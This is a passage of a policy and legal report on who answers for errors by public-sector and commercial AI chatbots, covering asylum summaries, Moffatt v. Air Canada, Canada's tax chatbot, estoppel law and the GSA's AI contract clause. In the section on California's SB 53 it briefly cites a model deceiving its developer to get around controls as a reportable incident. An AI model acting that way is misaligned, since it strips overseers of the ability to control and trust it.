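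Regulators have more power but are further from the daily work. Britain's data protection regulator can act on inaccurate personal data, but a claimant who doesn't know the summary exists is unlikely to complain about it. The immigration inspector may by law investigate individual cases only to examine a general problem. VA's inspector general did review a general problem, but began two years or more after some of the department's own staff had started warning about the risks of generative AI.

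### Why ordinary errors fall below the thresholds

California has one of the best-known laws on reporting AI incidents, but it would not cover the asylum summary. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

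- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

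A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A wrong answer could kill a patient without being a reportable incident under this law. If Copilot Chat omitted a drug allergy and a doctor prescribed the drug, nobody would have stolen the model or lost control of it, and far fewer than 50 people would be harmed. The duty to report also belongs to the model's developer, which might never hear about the death. VA would have no duty under this law.

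The high threshold makes sense for an emergency office. VA's reporting system alone receives nearly 500 submissions a day, and an office that received that many reports of wrong chatbot answers could miss one about a stolen model. Other organizations have their own reporting duties, including the 72-hour notice in GSA's new contract clause and the reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act. None of this gives an agency a routine way to report that a tool gets one summary in six or seven wrong. For errors like these, a threshold based on repetition would work better than one based on severity. For example, the Home Office could be required to notify its suppliers and publish a notice whenever more than 10 percent of a monthly sample failed.

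Voluntary databases accept less serious cases. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, and its editors decide what to include. It has an entry on New York's chatbot. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news. Both are useful for seeing what has gone wrong elsewhere, but they depend heavily on journalists. New York's errors were easy to publish because anyone could reproduce them. Asylum interviews are confidential, and the applicant, who has the strongest reason to publicize a faulty summary, does not know it exists.

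### The official as a safety check

Both departments ultimately rely on an official to notice what the tool got wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, protecting the system as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but reliance on automation had also left them with little practice for that situation.

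The term does not fit every official who approves an AI draft. A doctor who has just seen a patient can notice that the scribe's note names the wrong knee and correct it. The same doctor may be unable to check a chat tool's summary of ten years of records without reading the records herself, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat for their own review, but they used prompts they had tested and checked the output against the original documents. They had months for work that a doctor may have to do in minutes.

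Asylum caseworkers have the authority to reject a summary, but the time savings suggest that many do not check it fully. In the pilot, caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32 percent) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reading a summary and still reading the whole transcript as carefully as before should take longer, so at least part of the saving probably comes from reading the transcript less closely.

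Some of it has an innocent explanation. Pilot users said the summary refreshed their memory, and in Tuckett's survey 73 percent of caseworkers said the interviewer always or often decided the claim in their unit. An interviewer may remember that the threats came from the police. But caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, and whoever took over an unfinished case would have only the documents. The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made them slower to check.

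Working conditions make careful checking harder still. About 84 percent of the caseworkers in the survey believed senior managers prioritized quantity over quality. The department raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters without permission. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. The incidents show that formal rules do not reliably control how people under pressure use AI, and the department's main safeguard is a rule to read everything.

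In a March 2026 legal opinion for Open Rights Group, lawyers warned that decisions may be unlawful if caseworkers rely on a summary and miss relevant evidence. They found no safeguard requiring caseworkers to compare the summary with its source, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office would answer that caseworkers must read the source anyway, but that protects the department better than the claimant, because it treats any error in a summary as a caseworker's failure to read.

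The share of cases that go forward with an uncorrected error is *f*(1 − *c*), where *f* is the share of summaries that are faulty and *c* is the share of those that caseworkers catch. If 15 percent of summaries are faulty and caseworkers catch nine in ten, 15 of every 1,000 cases go forward with an uncorrected error. If they catch only half, 75 do. The department has published estimates of *f* but not of *c*. The pilot could not measure *c* because specialists had already removed the summaries they found to be faulty.

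The Home Office could measure it by planting errors in the summaries of practice cases and counting how many caseworkers noticed them under their usual time limits. VA could do the same with clinicians before it starts penalizing them for inappropriate use. If most caseworkers or clinicians missed the same planted error, punishing one of them for missing it in a real case would be a clear example of what Elish describes.

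## Air Canada and Canada's tax chatbot: what a misled person can recover

Better error reports might protect future asylum claimants, but they don't compensate someone who has already suffered a loss. The best-known person to recover money over a chatbot's mistake is Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars. Someone misled by a government chatbot would usually find it much harder to win compensation.

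### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after the trip.

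Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the call covered late applications. Moffatt applied on November 17 and exchanged emails with Air Canada for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

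Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss. The person suing must prove that the other side owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused them a loss.

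Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should check one part against another. The airline also relied on its tariff, the published terms of its contract with passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected that defense.

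Rivers calculated that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 for the two flights, including taxes and charges. He awarded $650.88 for the overpayment, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The award appears to be $10 too low, because the two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36 but the decision uses $1,630.36.

Nobody established why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need to know, because he held the airline responsible for everything on its website. This is the most useful part of the ruling for anyone like the shopkeeper who was told not to worry about cash, because a customer with a screenshot can make a claim without working out whether the page, the search, the prompt or the model failed.

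### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court, or even the tribunal itself in later cases. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, acknowledges that the Air Canada ruling is "not a court decision". In an email to other legal scholars (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision in which the tribunal analyzed the problem "only rather superficially".

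That criticism fits the finding of negligence best. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he cited no evidence about how the airline had tested it. He seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot and the page. A defendant with better records could contest that inference. Britain's GDS, for example, could produce test results, specialists' reviews and a list of guardrails, and argue that a chatbot can be wrong one time in ten even when its makers take reasonable care.

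Because Air Canada did not produce its tariff, it also remains unclear what the terms were and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer, questions Low (2024) raised in a reply on the same mailing list. The decision mentions no supplier, so it does not settle how an airline and a software company would share the cost.

The case may also have little to do with modern AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the fare policy as fabricated and uses it to illustrate AI hallucinations. But Moffatt's conversation was 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer could equally have come from a script that somebody wrote badly or forgot to update. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools. On this more cautious reading, the ruling is no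 less relevant to government, because many government chatbots still run on scripts.

### Later rulings and the force of a disclaimer

Courts have since been more lenient toward companies that make general-purpose chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost. One of the judge's reasons was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had grounds to doubt what ChatGPT told him.

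The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a similar result in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for the company behind it. The court also found that the company had warned users and taken reasonable precautions, and that the user had not proved a loss.

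By contrast, a court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025 over a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Grok had posted the statement from its own account on X, and the court treated it as xAI's statement.

These cases involve different countries and different legal claims, so they don't form a single rule. But they suggest that it matters a lot whether an organization answers under its own name and whether the question is about its own business. Air Canada was answering under its own name about its own fares, while OpenAI was supplying a general tool that people could ask about anything. A government assistant is much more like Air Canada's chatbot, because the agency offers it under its own name to explain its own rules. The model maker's position is closer to OpenAI's.

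*Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords case that established liability for careless statements in Britain, concerned a bank that had given a reference "without responsibility". The claimant lost because of those words. A disclaimer can therefore defeat a claim, but it works best when the reader is a business that could easily have checked elsewhere. Moffatt's case did not test a disclaimer, because Rivers mentioned no warning on the chatbot. His remark that customers need not double-check one part of a website against another would count against a notice like MyCity's, which told business owners to do that.

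Legislation can limit disclaimers too. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair notice does not bind a consumer, and the Act treats the activities of government departments as business. A court might therefore refuse to enforce the GOV.UK app's exclusion of liability for negligence, but the user would first have to show that GDS owed them a duty of care.

### Charlie's six questions

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. It had cost more than $18 million by late 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), citing the National Post. The version government auditors tested followed rules and did not generate new text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025).

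The test was a small part of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit mainly about telephone service. The auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. It answered two accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six accurately. At a parliamentary hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, the MP Anthony Housefather asked how the government's specialized tool could be worse than the average tool available to everyone. Part of the reason may be that a rule-based chatbot can't usefully answer questions outside its prepared replies. The auditors noted that Charlie's answers tended to be brief, with little context.

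Six questions are far too few to measure accuracy. If the auditors had drawn them at random, two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy between about 4 and 78 percent. Even if Charlie and the other tools were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The result is a good reason to run a proper test, but the audit was not precise enough to support the "33 percent accurate" in some headlines.

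The agency's human employees also often gave inaccurate answers to general questions. In 167 calls, the auditors got accurate answers to such questions 17 percent of the time for individual taxes, 54 percent for business taxes and 56 percent for benefits. A taxpayer who distrusted Charlie and called the agency instead could therefore have gotten a worse answer. Employees did much better with questions about a caller's own account, answering 93 percent accurately for individual taxes.

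The agency accepted the audit's recommendations, but none of them was about Charlie. In the section on the chatbot test, the auditors referred readers to a recommendation on accuracy that covers only how the agency evaluates and coaches its telephone staff. In its opening statement to Parliament's public accounts committee, published in the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency discussed the accuracy of calls but not Charlie's score. It promised that a newer generative AI chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000.

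That chatbot had been in public testing since March 2025. The agency had planned to run it alongside Charlie during the tax season, according to the Union of Taxation Employees' *Minutes of the Technological Change Sub-Committee Meeting*. The auditors' score is therefore weak evidence of the newer chatbot's accuracy. iPhone in Canada reports that the newer chatbot was about 90 percent accurate in tests before the November upgrade, but that there is no confirmed figure for real use. The agency counted more than 1.5 million chatbot questions between April and August 2025. At 90 percent accuracy, that many questions would produce about 150,000 wrong answers.

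When the agency's reviewers found that a telephone employee had given a caller wrong information, nobody corrected it with the caller, even though the agency had a recording of the call and often knew who the caller was. The new chatbot makes such a correction even harder because it tells users not to enter their name or social insurance number.

### What a misled taxpayer could get

Suppose a homeowner asks the agency's chatbot how long she has to claim a $3,000 rebate. It says three years, but the deadline is two, and the agency rejects her claim. The test that Moffatt passed would be harder for her:

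| What she must prove | Moffatt against Air Canada | The homeowner against the tax agency |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Yes, because the airline was selling a service to a customer | Uncertain, because the agency sells her nothing and administers the law for everyone |
| Untrue or misleading statement | Yes; the airline's own page contradicted it | Easy to prove if she saved the answer |
| Negligence | Yes, on thin evidence | Depends on how the agency tested the chatbot and what it did about known errors |
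| Reasonable reliance | Yes; customers need not double-check | Weaker if a notice told her to check |
| Loss | $650.88 | $3,000, if she would otherwise have applied in time |

The new chatbot carries a notice that its information "may not be fully accurate" and is not professional advice, according to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*. The agency would rely on that notice, and a misled taxpayer would reply that the agency had offered the chatbot to answer exactly the kind of question she asked.

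She can at least sue under Canadian law, because governments there can be liable for careless statements. The Supreme Court of Canada protected statements that reflect core policy decisions in *R. v. Imperial Tobacco* (2011), but a wrong deadline is not a policy decision. A chatbot's reply to her question may also create a closer relationship between her and the government than a page written for the general public, though a court would have to decide whether it is close enough.

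Her loss is clearer than most. If the chatbot had instead told her that some income was tax-free when it was not, the tax itself would not count as a loss, because she owed it all along. She could claim only for losses from what she did differently because of the answer, such as spending the money, missing a deadline or giving away a house.

The usual remedy for wrong tax advice is narrower than a negligence claim. Under section 220(3.1) of Canada's Income Tax Act, the agency may cancel penalties and interest. Its briefing for the committee lists incorrect information from the agency among the possible reasons. Taxpayers can apply online, and officials decide case by case. But this does not reduce the tax itself. In *2237065 Ontario Inc. v. The Queen*, the agency reassessed an incorporated truck driver who had followed its information, as Rotfleisch recounts in *Why taxpayers cannot rely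 on advice from the CRA*. The Tax Court dismissed the appeal because it could not grant relief on a question of law, according to Mondaq's *Taxpayer reassessed for acting on information given to him by the CRA*. Cancelling penalties and interest would not help the homeowner, who owes neither.

She could also complain. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises "complete, accurate, clear and timely information", and the agency told Parliament that taxpayers misled by its call centres could use its complaint procedures. The Western Standard reports that federal judges have found that the Bill of Rights has no legal force. A complaint may bring an apology or a corrected page, but she cannot use it to force the agency to pay her.

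### Why governments are harder to hold to wrong advice

In the leading American case, Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to work extra hours as a school bus driver and asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing benefits. The office told him a rule that Congress had changed several years earlier and gave him an outdated form that confirmed it. Richmond earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. He argued that the government should have to honor what its employees had told him, a principle called estoppel.

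The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorized them. Congress had not authorized a pension for people who earned as much as Richmond did, and an employee's mistake could not change that. The court did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but it left almost no room for claims to public money. If a federal chatbot repeated an old benefits page, as the Navy office had repeated an old form, the person who relied on it would face the same obstacle.

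A negligence claim in the federal courts fails for another reason. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when its employees are careless, but it excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied that exception to careless statements as well as deliberate lies. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, almost exactly the kind of claim Congress excluded.

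In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must cancel a penalty caused by its wrong written advice, but only if the taxpayer had asked a specific question in writing, gave adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the reply. The advice must also come from an officer or employee of the agency. A chatbot is neither, so a taxpayer would have to argue that its answer counts as the IRS's own. If that argument fails, the taxpayer may still avoid the penalty by showing good faith and reasonable cause, but the tax remains due.

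Cities have their own protection under state law. New York City once issued a permit for a 31-story apartment building on a site where the zoning allowed 19. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the extra floors, and the owner eventually had to remove 12 stories. After that ruling, a restaurant owner could hardly expect the city to waive a fine because its chatbot gave bad advice. If the owner had taken workers' tips on the chatbot's advice, the money would still belong to the workers under state law, whatever the city had promised.

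British law gives misled people somewhat more. The strict test that Which? described for tax advice comes from the doctrine of legitimate expectation, which lets courts hold public bodies to some of their promises. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a building where it had promised a severely disabled woman a home for life, partly because the promise concerned only a few people. A chatbot's error could reach thousands, at a much greater cost to the public. Courts are also reluctant to make an agency do what legislation forbids, such as ignoring a tax that is due.

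The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments, can recommend compensation when poor administration caused an injustice, without finding that anyone broke the law. A complainant must normally finish the department's own complaints procedure and then go through a member of Parliament. But the ombudsman cannot enforce its recommendations. In March 2024 it recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for women whom the government had told too late about a rise in their pension age. That December, the government accepted that it had made mistakes and apologized, but refused to pay.

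### Blank and Osofsky's case for reliance

American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky began studying this problem before agencies adopted large language models. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), they examined tools such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks users a series of questions before answering, and Emma, the immigration service's chatbot. They argue that these tools present complicated law as if it were simple, which they call "simplexity". An answer may leave out an exception or present one side of an unsettled question as settled. People are more likely to act on an automated reply than on a printed guide with the same flaws, because the reply seems personal, arrives at once and often contains no qualifications.

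The simplification can hurt people in either direction. A taxpayer who wrongly claims a deduction because of an automated answer may later face an audit and a penalty. Someone who is wrongly told that a deduction is unavailable pays too much and will probably never find out. Rules about estoppel and penalties would not help the second person, because nobody challenges the return.

Blank and Osofsky also object that the rules favor people with money. A wealthy taxpayer can buy a lawyer's written opinion and, if it turns out to be wrong, use it as a defense against penalties. A taxpayer who trusts the government's free tool may have no comparable protection, even though the government encouraged its use.

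They want agencies to disclose where automated guidance departs from the formal law, tell users plainly whether they can rely on it, keep a public archive of changes, let users keep a record of their exchange, and not penalize people who follow the guidance in good faith. They don't propose that a chatbot's mistake should change the tax code. They developed some of these ideas in a 2022 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and the Conference adopted recommendations on the subject that year.

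Language models make some of the proposals harder to carry out. The older tools gave prepared answers, so a lawyer could review each one and list its simplifications. A generative chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody can list in advance what it will leave out. This makes it more important to give users a dated copy of the answer, which would cost little and may be the only evidence of what the agency told them.

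There are strong arguments for the present rule. Tax and benefit laws are supposed to treat people in the same position alike, and they would not if one person paid less because of mistaken advice. Without the rule, officials or a contractor's software could also spend money that the legislature had never approved. In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court added that a government liable for its employees' statements would probably give out less information and control it more strictly, which would hurt everyone who benefits from mostly accurate advice. Replacing a helpful chatbot with one that answers every difficult question with a link would have the same effect.

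Automation raises the stakes for both the agency and the public because a chatbot can repeat the same error to thousands of people. If 10,000 people got the wrong rebate deadline and each lost $3,000, honoring the answer would cost the agency $30 million, a large sum for a single error. Under the present rule, those people bear the loss even though they did nothing wrong, while the agency keeps the savings from answering fewer calls. One traditional objection to honoring wrong answers is that people might invent conversations with officials, but that objection is weaker when the agency can check its chat logs.

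Automatic relief from penalties and interest is the easiest reform to defend, because it leaves the tax unchanged and costs little. Compensation for people like the homeowner is more difficult. A legislature could authorize it, up to a fixed limit, for losses that a person would have avoided with the right answer. This would satisfy the Supreme Court's objection in *Richmond* to payments that Congress had not approved. It would also give agencies a financial reason to test their chatbots.

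### When the wrong answer came from ChatGPT

All of these arguments depend on the public body having given the advice. A 2026 ruling in New South Wales, Australia, went against Inland Fireworks, a company that had relied on ChatGPT for a filing address. No public body had offered ChatGPT as a source for the address. The company would have had a more sympathetic case if it had relied on an official page or an assistant like Alaska's AVA, because a court or agency could hardly blame people for following its own directions.

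The consequences were more expensive in another New South Wales case from 2026, in which two directors of Lanmar, an engineering consultancy, asked ChatGPT how to force out a third. ChatGPT treated the dispute as a matter of employment law and suggested a process for managing the colleague's performance (The Lawyer Mag, *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, 2026). The court found that the two directors had acted oppressively, which is a wrong under Australian company law (discussed in Cole and Cooper, *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, 2026). It ordered them to sell the company, and their use of ChatGPT did not shift responsibility to its maker.

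The public AI tools did better than Charlie in the auditors' small test. But taxpayers misled by Charlie, unlike those misled by ChatGPT, could at least ask the tax agency to cancel penalties and interest because the agency had given them wrong information.

### Recovering the money from a supplier

An agency that pays a misled person, whether by court order or by choice, may want to recover the money from the company that caused the error. It would first have to prove which company that was. Moffatt did not have to show how the chatbot produced its wrong answer, but Air Canada would have had to in a claim against a software supplier. The agency would need the log, the prompts and the results of running the question again several times. If the error came from the agency's own out-of-date page, the agency itself would be at fault.

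An agency that builds most of its assistant itself has even fewer claims against suppliers. Canada.ca (2025) describes AI Answers, a Canadian government assistant that runs OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with separate prompts for ten institutions, including the tax agency. In its third trial, which ended in January 2026, 96.7 percent of its answers were accurate. If it gave the homeowner the wrong deadline because of a bad prompt or an outdated page, the government would be at fault. Only a model error could be OpenAI's fault, and the government might have to pursue that claim through a contract with Microsoft.

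The contract will probably let the government recover little from its supplier. Suppliers' standard terms for language models commonly disclaim accuracy, make the customer responsible for checking the output, and cap the supplier's liability at what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a US agency that bought Grok for 42 cents could recover at most 42 cents. A small integrator such as LawDroid or Citibot might accept a higher cap to win the work, but it could not pay $30 million without insurance.

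The misled person could try suing the supplier directly. Government contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity, though American courts sometimes protect a contractor that did what the government told it to do. The larger obstacle is that courts rarely make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss, and the homeowner has probably never heard of the company that supplied the model. Courts treat physical harm differently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed against the chatbot's maker and against Google, which the family accused of supplying part of the technology. The EU's new product liability rules also apply to software, but they are meant for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover a missed rebate.

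In the United States, an agency's legal protection also shields its suppliers in practice. If a person misled by a federal chatbot cannot recover anything from the agency, the agency has no payment to pass on to the supplier, so the supplier loses nothing, however many people the chatbot misled. A contract can still make the supplier pay for errors, for example by requiring it to investigate and fix them at its own expense or accept a lower fee, but the agency has to negotiate those terms in advance.

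## The US procurement clause that divides duties among suppliers

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for the language models that agencies buy through its contracts. GSA published a first draft on March 6 and a much revised one on June 17, then issued the clause for immediate use in October. The June draft shows how GSA proposed to divide the duties, but GSA could still change details after that, so contracts since may be worded differently. The two drafts differ most on how far a contractor is responsible for companies it does not control.

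### A contractor responsible for every supplier

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had only two categories of company. The "Contractor" signed the contract with GSA. A "Service Provider" was any company outside the contract, whether or not it was a subcontractor, that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". The Contractor was responsible for every Service Provider's compliance with the clause.

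In the sale of Grok to agencies, the reseller Carahsoft would have been the contractor and xAI a Service Provider. If xAI had changed Grok without the required notice, Carahsoft would have been responsible. This arrangement is convenient for an agency, which can call one company without working out which part failed. But Carahsoft would have carried the risk of xAI's conduct, on a product that sold for 42 cents, even though it can't foresee or stop xAI's updates.

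The draft would also override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or its suppliers and prohibit AI components from outside the United States. Contractors objected. On March 19, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of the next update to its schedule contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

### Anthropic and "any lawful Government purpose"

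GSA published the March draft about a week after the government broke with Anthropic over the company's usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, after which Anthropic went to court.

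A government can reasonably object when a private company forbids something the law allows. A model maker can reply that it knows better than its customers where the model is unreliable, and that no company has to sell its product for every legal use.

The March draft favored the government. It let agencies use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose", under a license that the contractor could not withdraw. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies, though no supplier had to retrain its model to comply. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft directly after the "very public breakup". But GSA had circulated a version in January, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and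 Delmare, 2026), so it is unclear whether the dispute shaped the license or only drew attention to it.

For an assistant that advises the public, the ban on refusals was more troubling than the license. If a contractor had decided on its own that its assistant should decline to answer when the documents did not support an answer, the ban might have required it to remove that safeguard. The safeguard would have been easier to defend if the agency had ordered it, because it would have carried out the agency's policy.

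GSA dropped the broad license in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new license as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. A model maker's usage policy would now conflict with the license only if an agency bought the model for a use the maker forbids, which is unlikely with a benefits assistant.

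Lawyers disagree about whether GSA kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that GSA kept, while Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that GSA removed it. The second reading is more likely, because contractors went through the June draft almost paragraph by paragraph in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), and they are unlikely to have overlooked a rule that stopped their products from refusing requests.

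### Four roles in place of one

In June, GSA replaced the single Service Provider with four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarizes their definitions, which use LLM for large language model.

| Role | What the company does | Nearest party in the earlier cases | Duties that depend most on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the model | Model maker | Supplying results of bias tests; warning that a model will change or retire |
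| LLM System Operator | Hosts and runs the model | Cloud host | Encrypting government data and keeping it apart from other customers' data |
| LLM System Integrator | Selects and adapts the model, including its system prompt, documents and guardrails | Integrator | Keeping partisan judgments out of prompts and documents; noticing when a new setting makes answers worse |
| LLM Service Provider | Delivers the finished application to government users | Often the integrator, or a model maker that sells its own chat product | Exporting records; showing how the assistant reached an answer |

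Each role has its own flow-down clause, a set of terms the main contractor must pass on to the company in that role. The last column pairs duties in the main clause with the company best able to perform them, but each flow-down clause specifies which paragraphs legally bind that role. A company with several roles receives a clause for each. In the Grok subscription, xAI trains the model, writes the basic instructions and delivers the product, so it would receive at least three.

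A reseller that only passes on a finished product does not clearly fit any of the four roles. Carahsoft would owe its duties as the main contractor. It would have to exercise "due diligence" in choosing and overseeing the other companies, which it could show either by passing on the flow-down clauses or by getting each company to sign a statement that it had carried out the requirements.

This is fairer to the reseller than the March draft, but it could leave the agency without recourse. Suppose xAI signs the statement and then changes Grok without warning. The agency has no contract with xAI, and Carahsoft can use the statement as evidence of its diligence. Carahsoft could pursue xAI for breaking its promise, but it may have lost very little money and have no reason to sue its own supplier. The draft doesn't fully resolve this, because other paragraphs still require the contractor itself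 to notify the agency of changes. Pullin and colleagues conclude that the draft leaves contractors with the burden of ensuring compliance by companies that may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

The contractor must also tell the agency which models it uses and which company fills each role. This requirement would have settled who built New York's chatbot, at least for the city. The disclosure goes to the contracting officer, who manages the contract, and not to the public. If the contract sets no date, the disclosure is due within 120 days of the start of work, so an assistant could be answering the public for months before the agency receives it.

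### Who owns the prompt and the log

Under the June draft, the government owns all "Government Data," which means everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. Inputs expressly include system prompts, so an agency owns any system prompt an integrator writes for it and can ask for it after the assistant gives a wrong answer.

The definition excludes material that a contractor created before the contract or developed independently. A model maker's standard instructions, which it adds for all its customers, would probably be excluded. Grok's posts about Hitler followed a change to instructions of this kind. The draft also protects trade secrets, and a maker might argue that its hidden instructions qualify. An agency could therefore own every instruction written for it but have no clear right to read the maker's own instructions.

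The definition of outputs includes logs. The contractor must be able to export the history of questions and answers in a standard format, which would give investigators much of what they need. But the contractor must delete all government data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Its duty to preserve logs for at least 90 days applies only after a security incident. Someone who was wrongly told not to apply for a benefit might not complain until a year later, so the agency has to export the records before the contractor deletes them.

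Privacy rules in the clause make some errors harder to investigate. Contractors need automated controls that prevent their staff from reading government data during normal operations, and audit logs must track activity without capturing the data itself. A log that stores only fingerprints of each exchange, like the one Ojewale and colleagues built, would suit this rule. But an integrator needs to see a question to find out why the assistant misread it. Speakers at GSA's public listening session on July 14 asked for troubleshooting exceptions, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The draft lets the contracting officer authorize exceptions, and an agency would be wise to arrange one before anything goes wrong.

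The ban on using government data to improve models has a similar drawback. It protects people who type personal details into an assistant, but it stops a model maker from training on the wrong answers an agency finds. As with the Home Office's confidential interviews, the agency could still send the maker an invented example.

The March draft would have made answers easier to trace. It required a summary of the steps between question and answer, including the passages retrieved and which model the system chose and why. From that summary, America.gov's operators could have told whether Gemini or Grok had refused a question. Pullin and colleagues report that the oversight requirements remain in the June version and still cover retrieval. Some speakers in July wanted the model's full reasoning because they thought a summary could give a false sense of security.

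### Warnings and tests

The June draft requires 30 days' written notice before a planned "material change", such as a new model or a new company in one of the four roles. Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new versions during an evaluation period. The March draft set that period at 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

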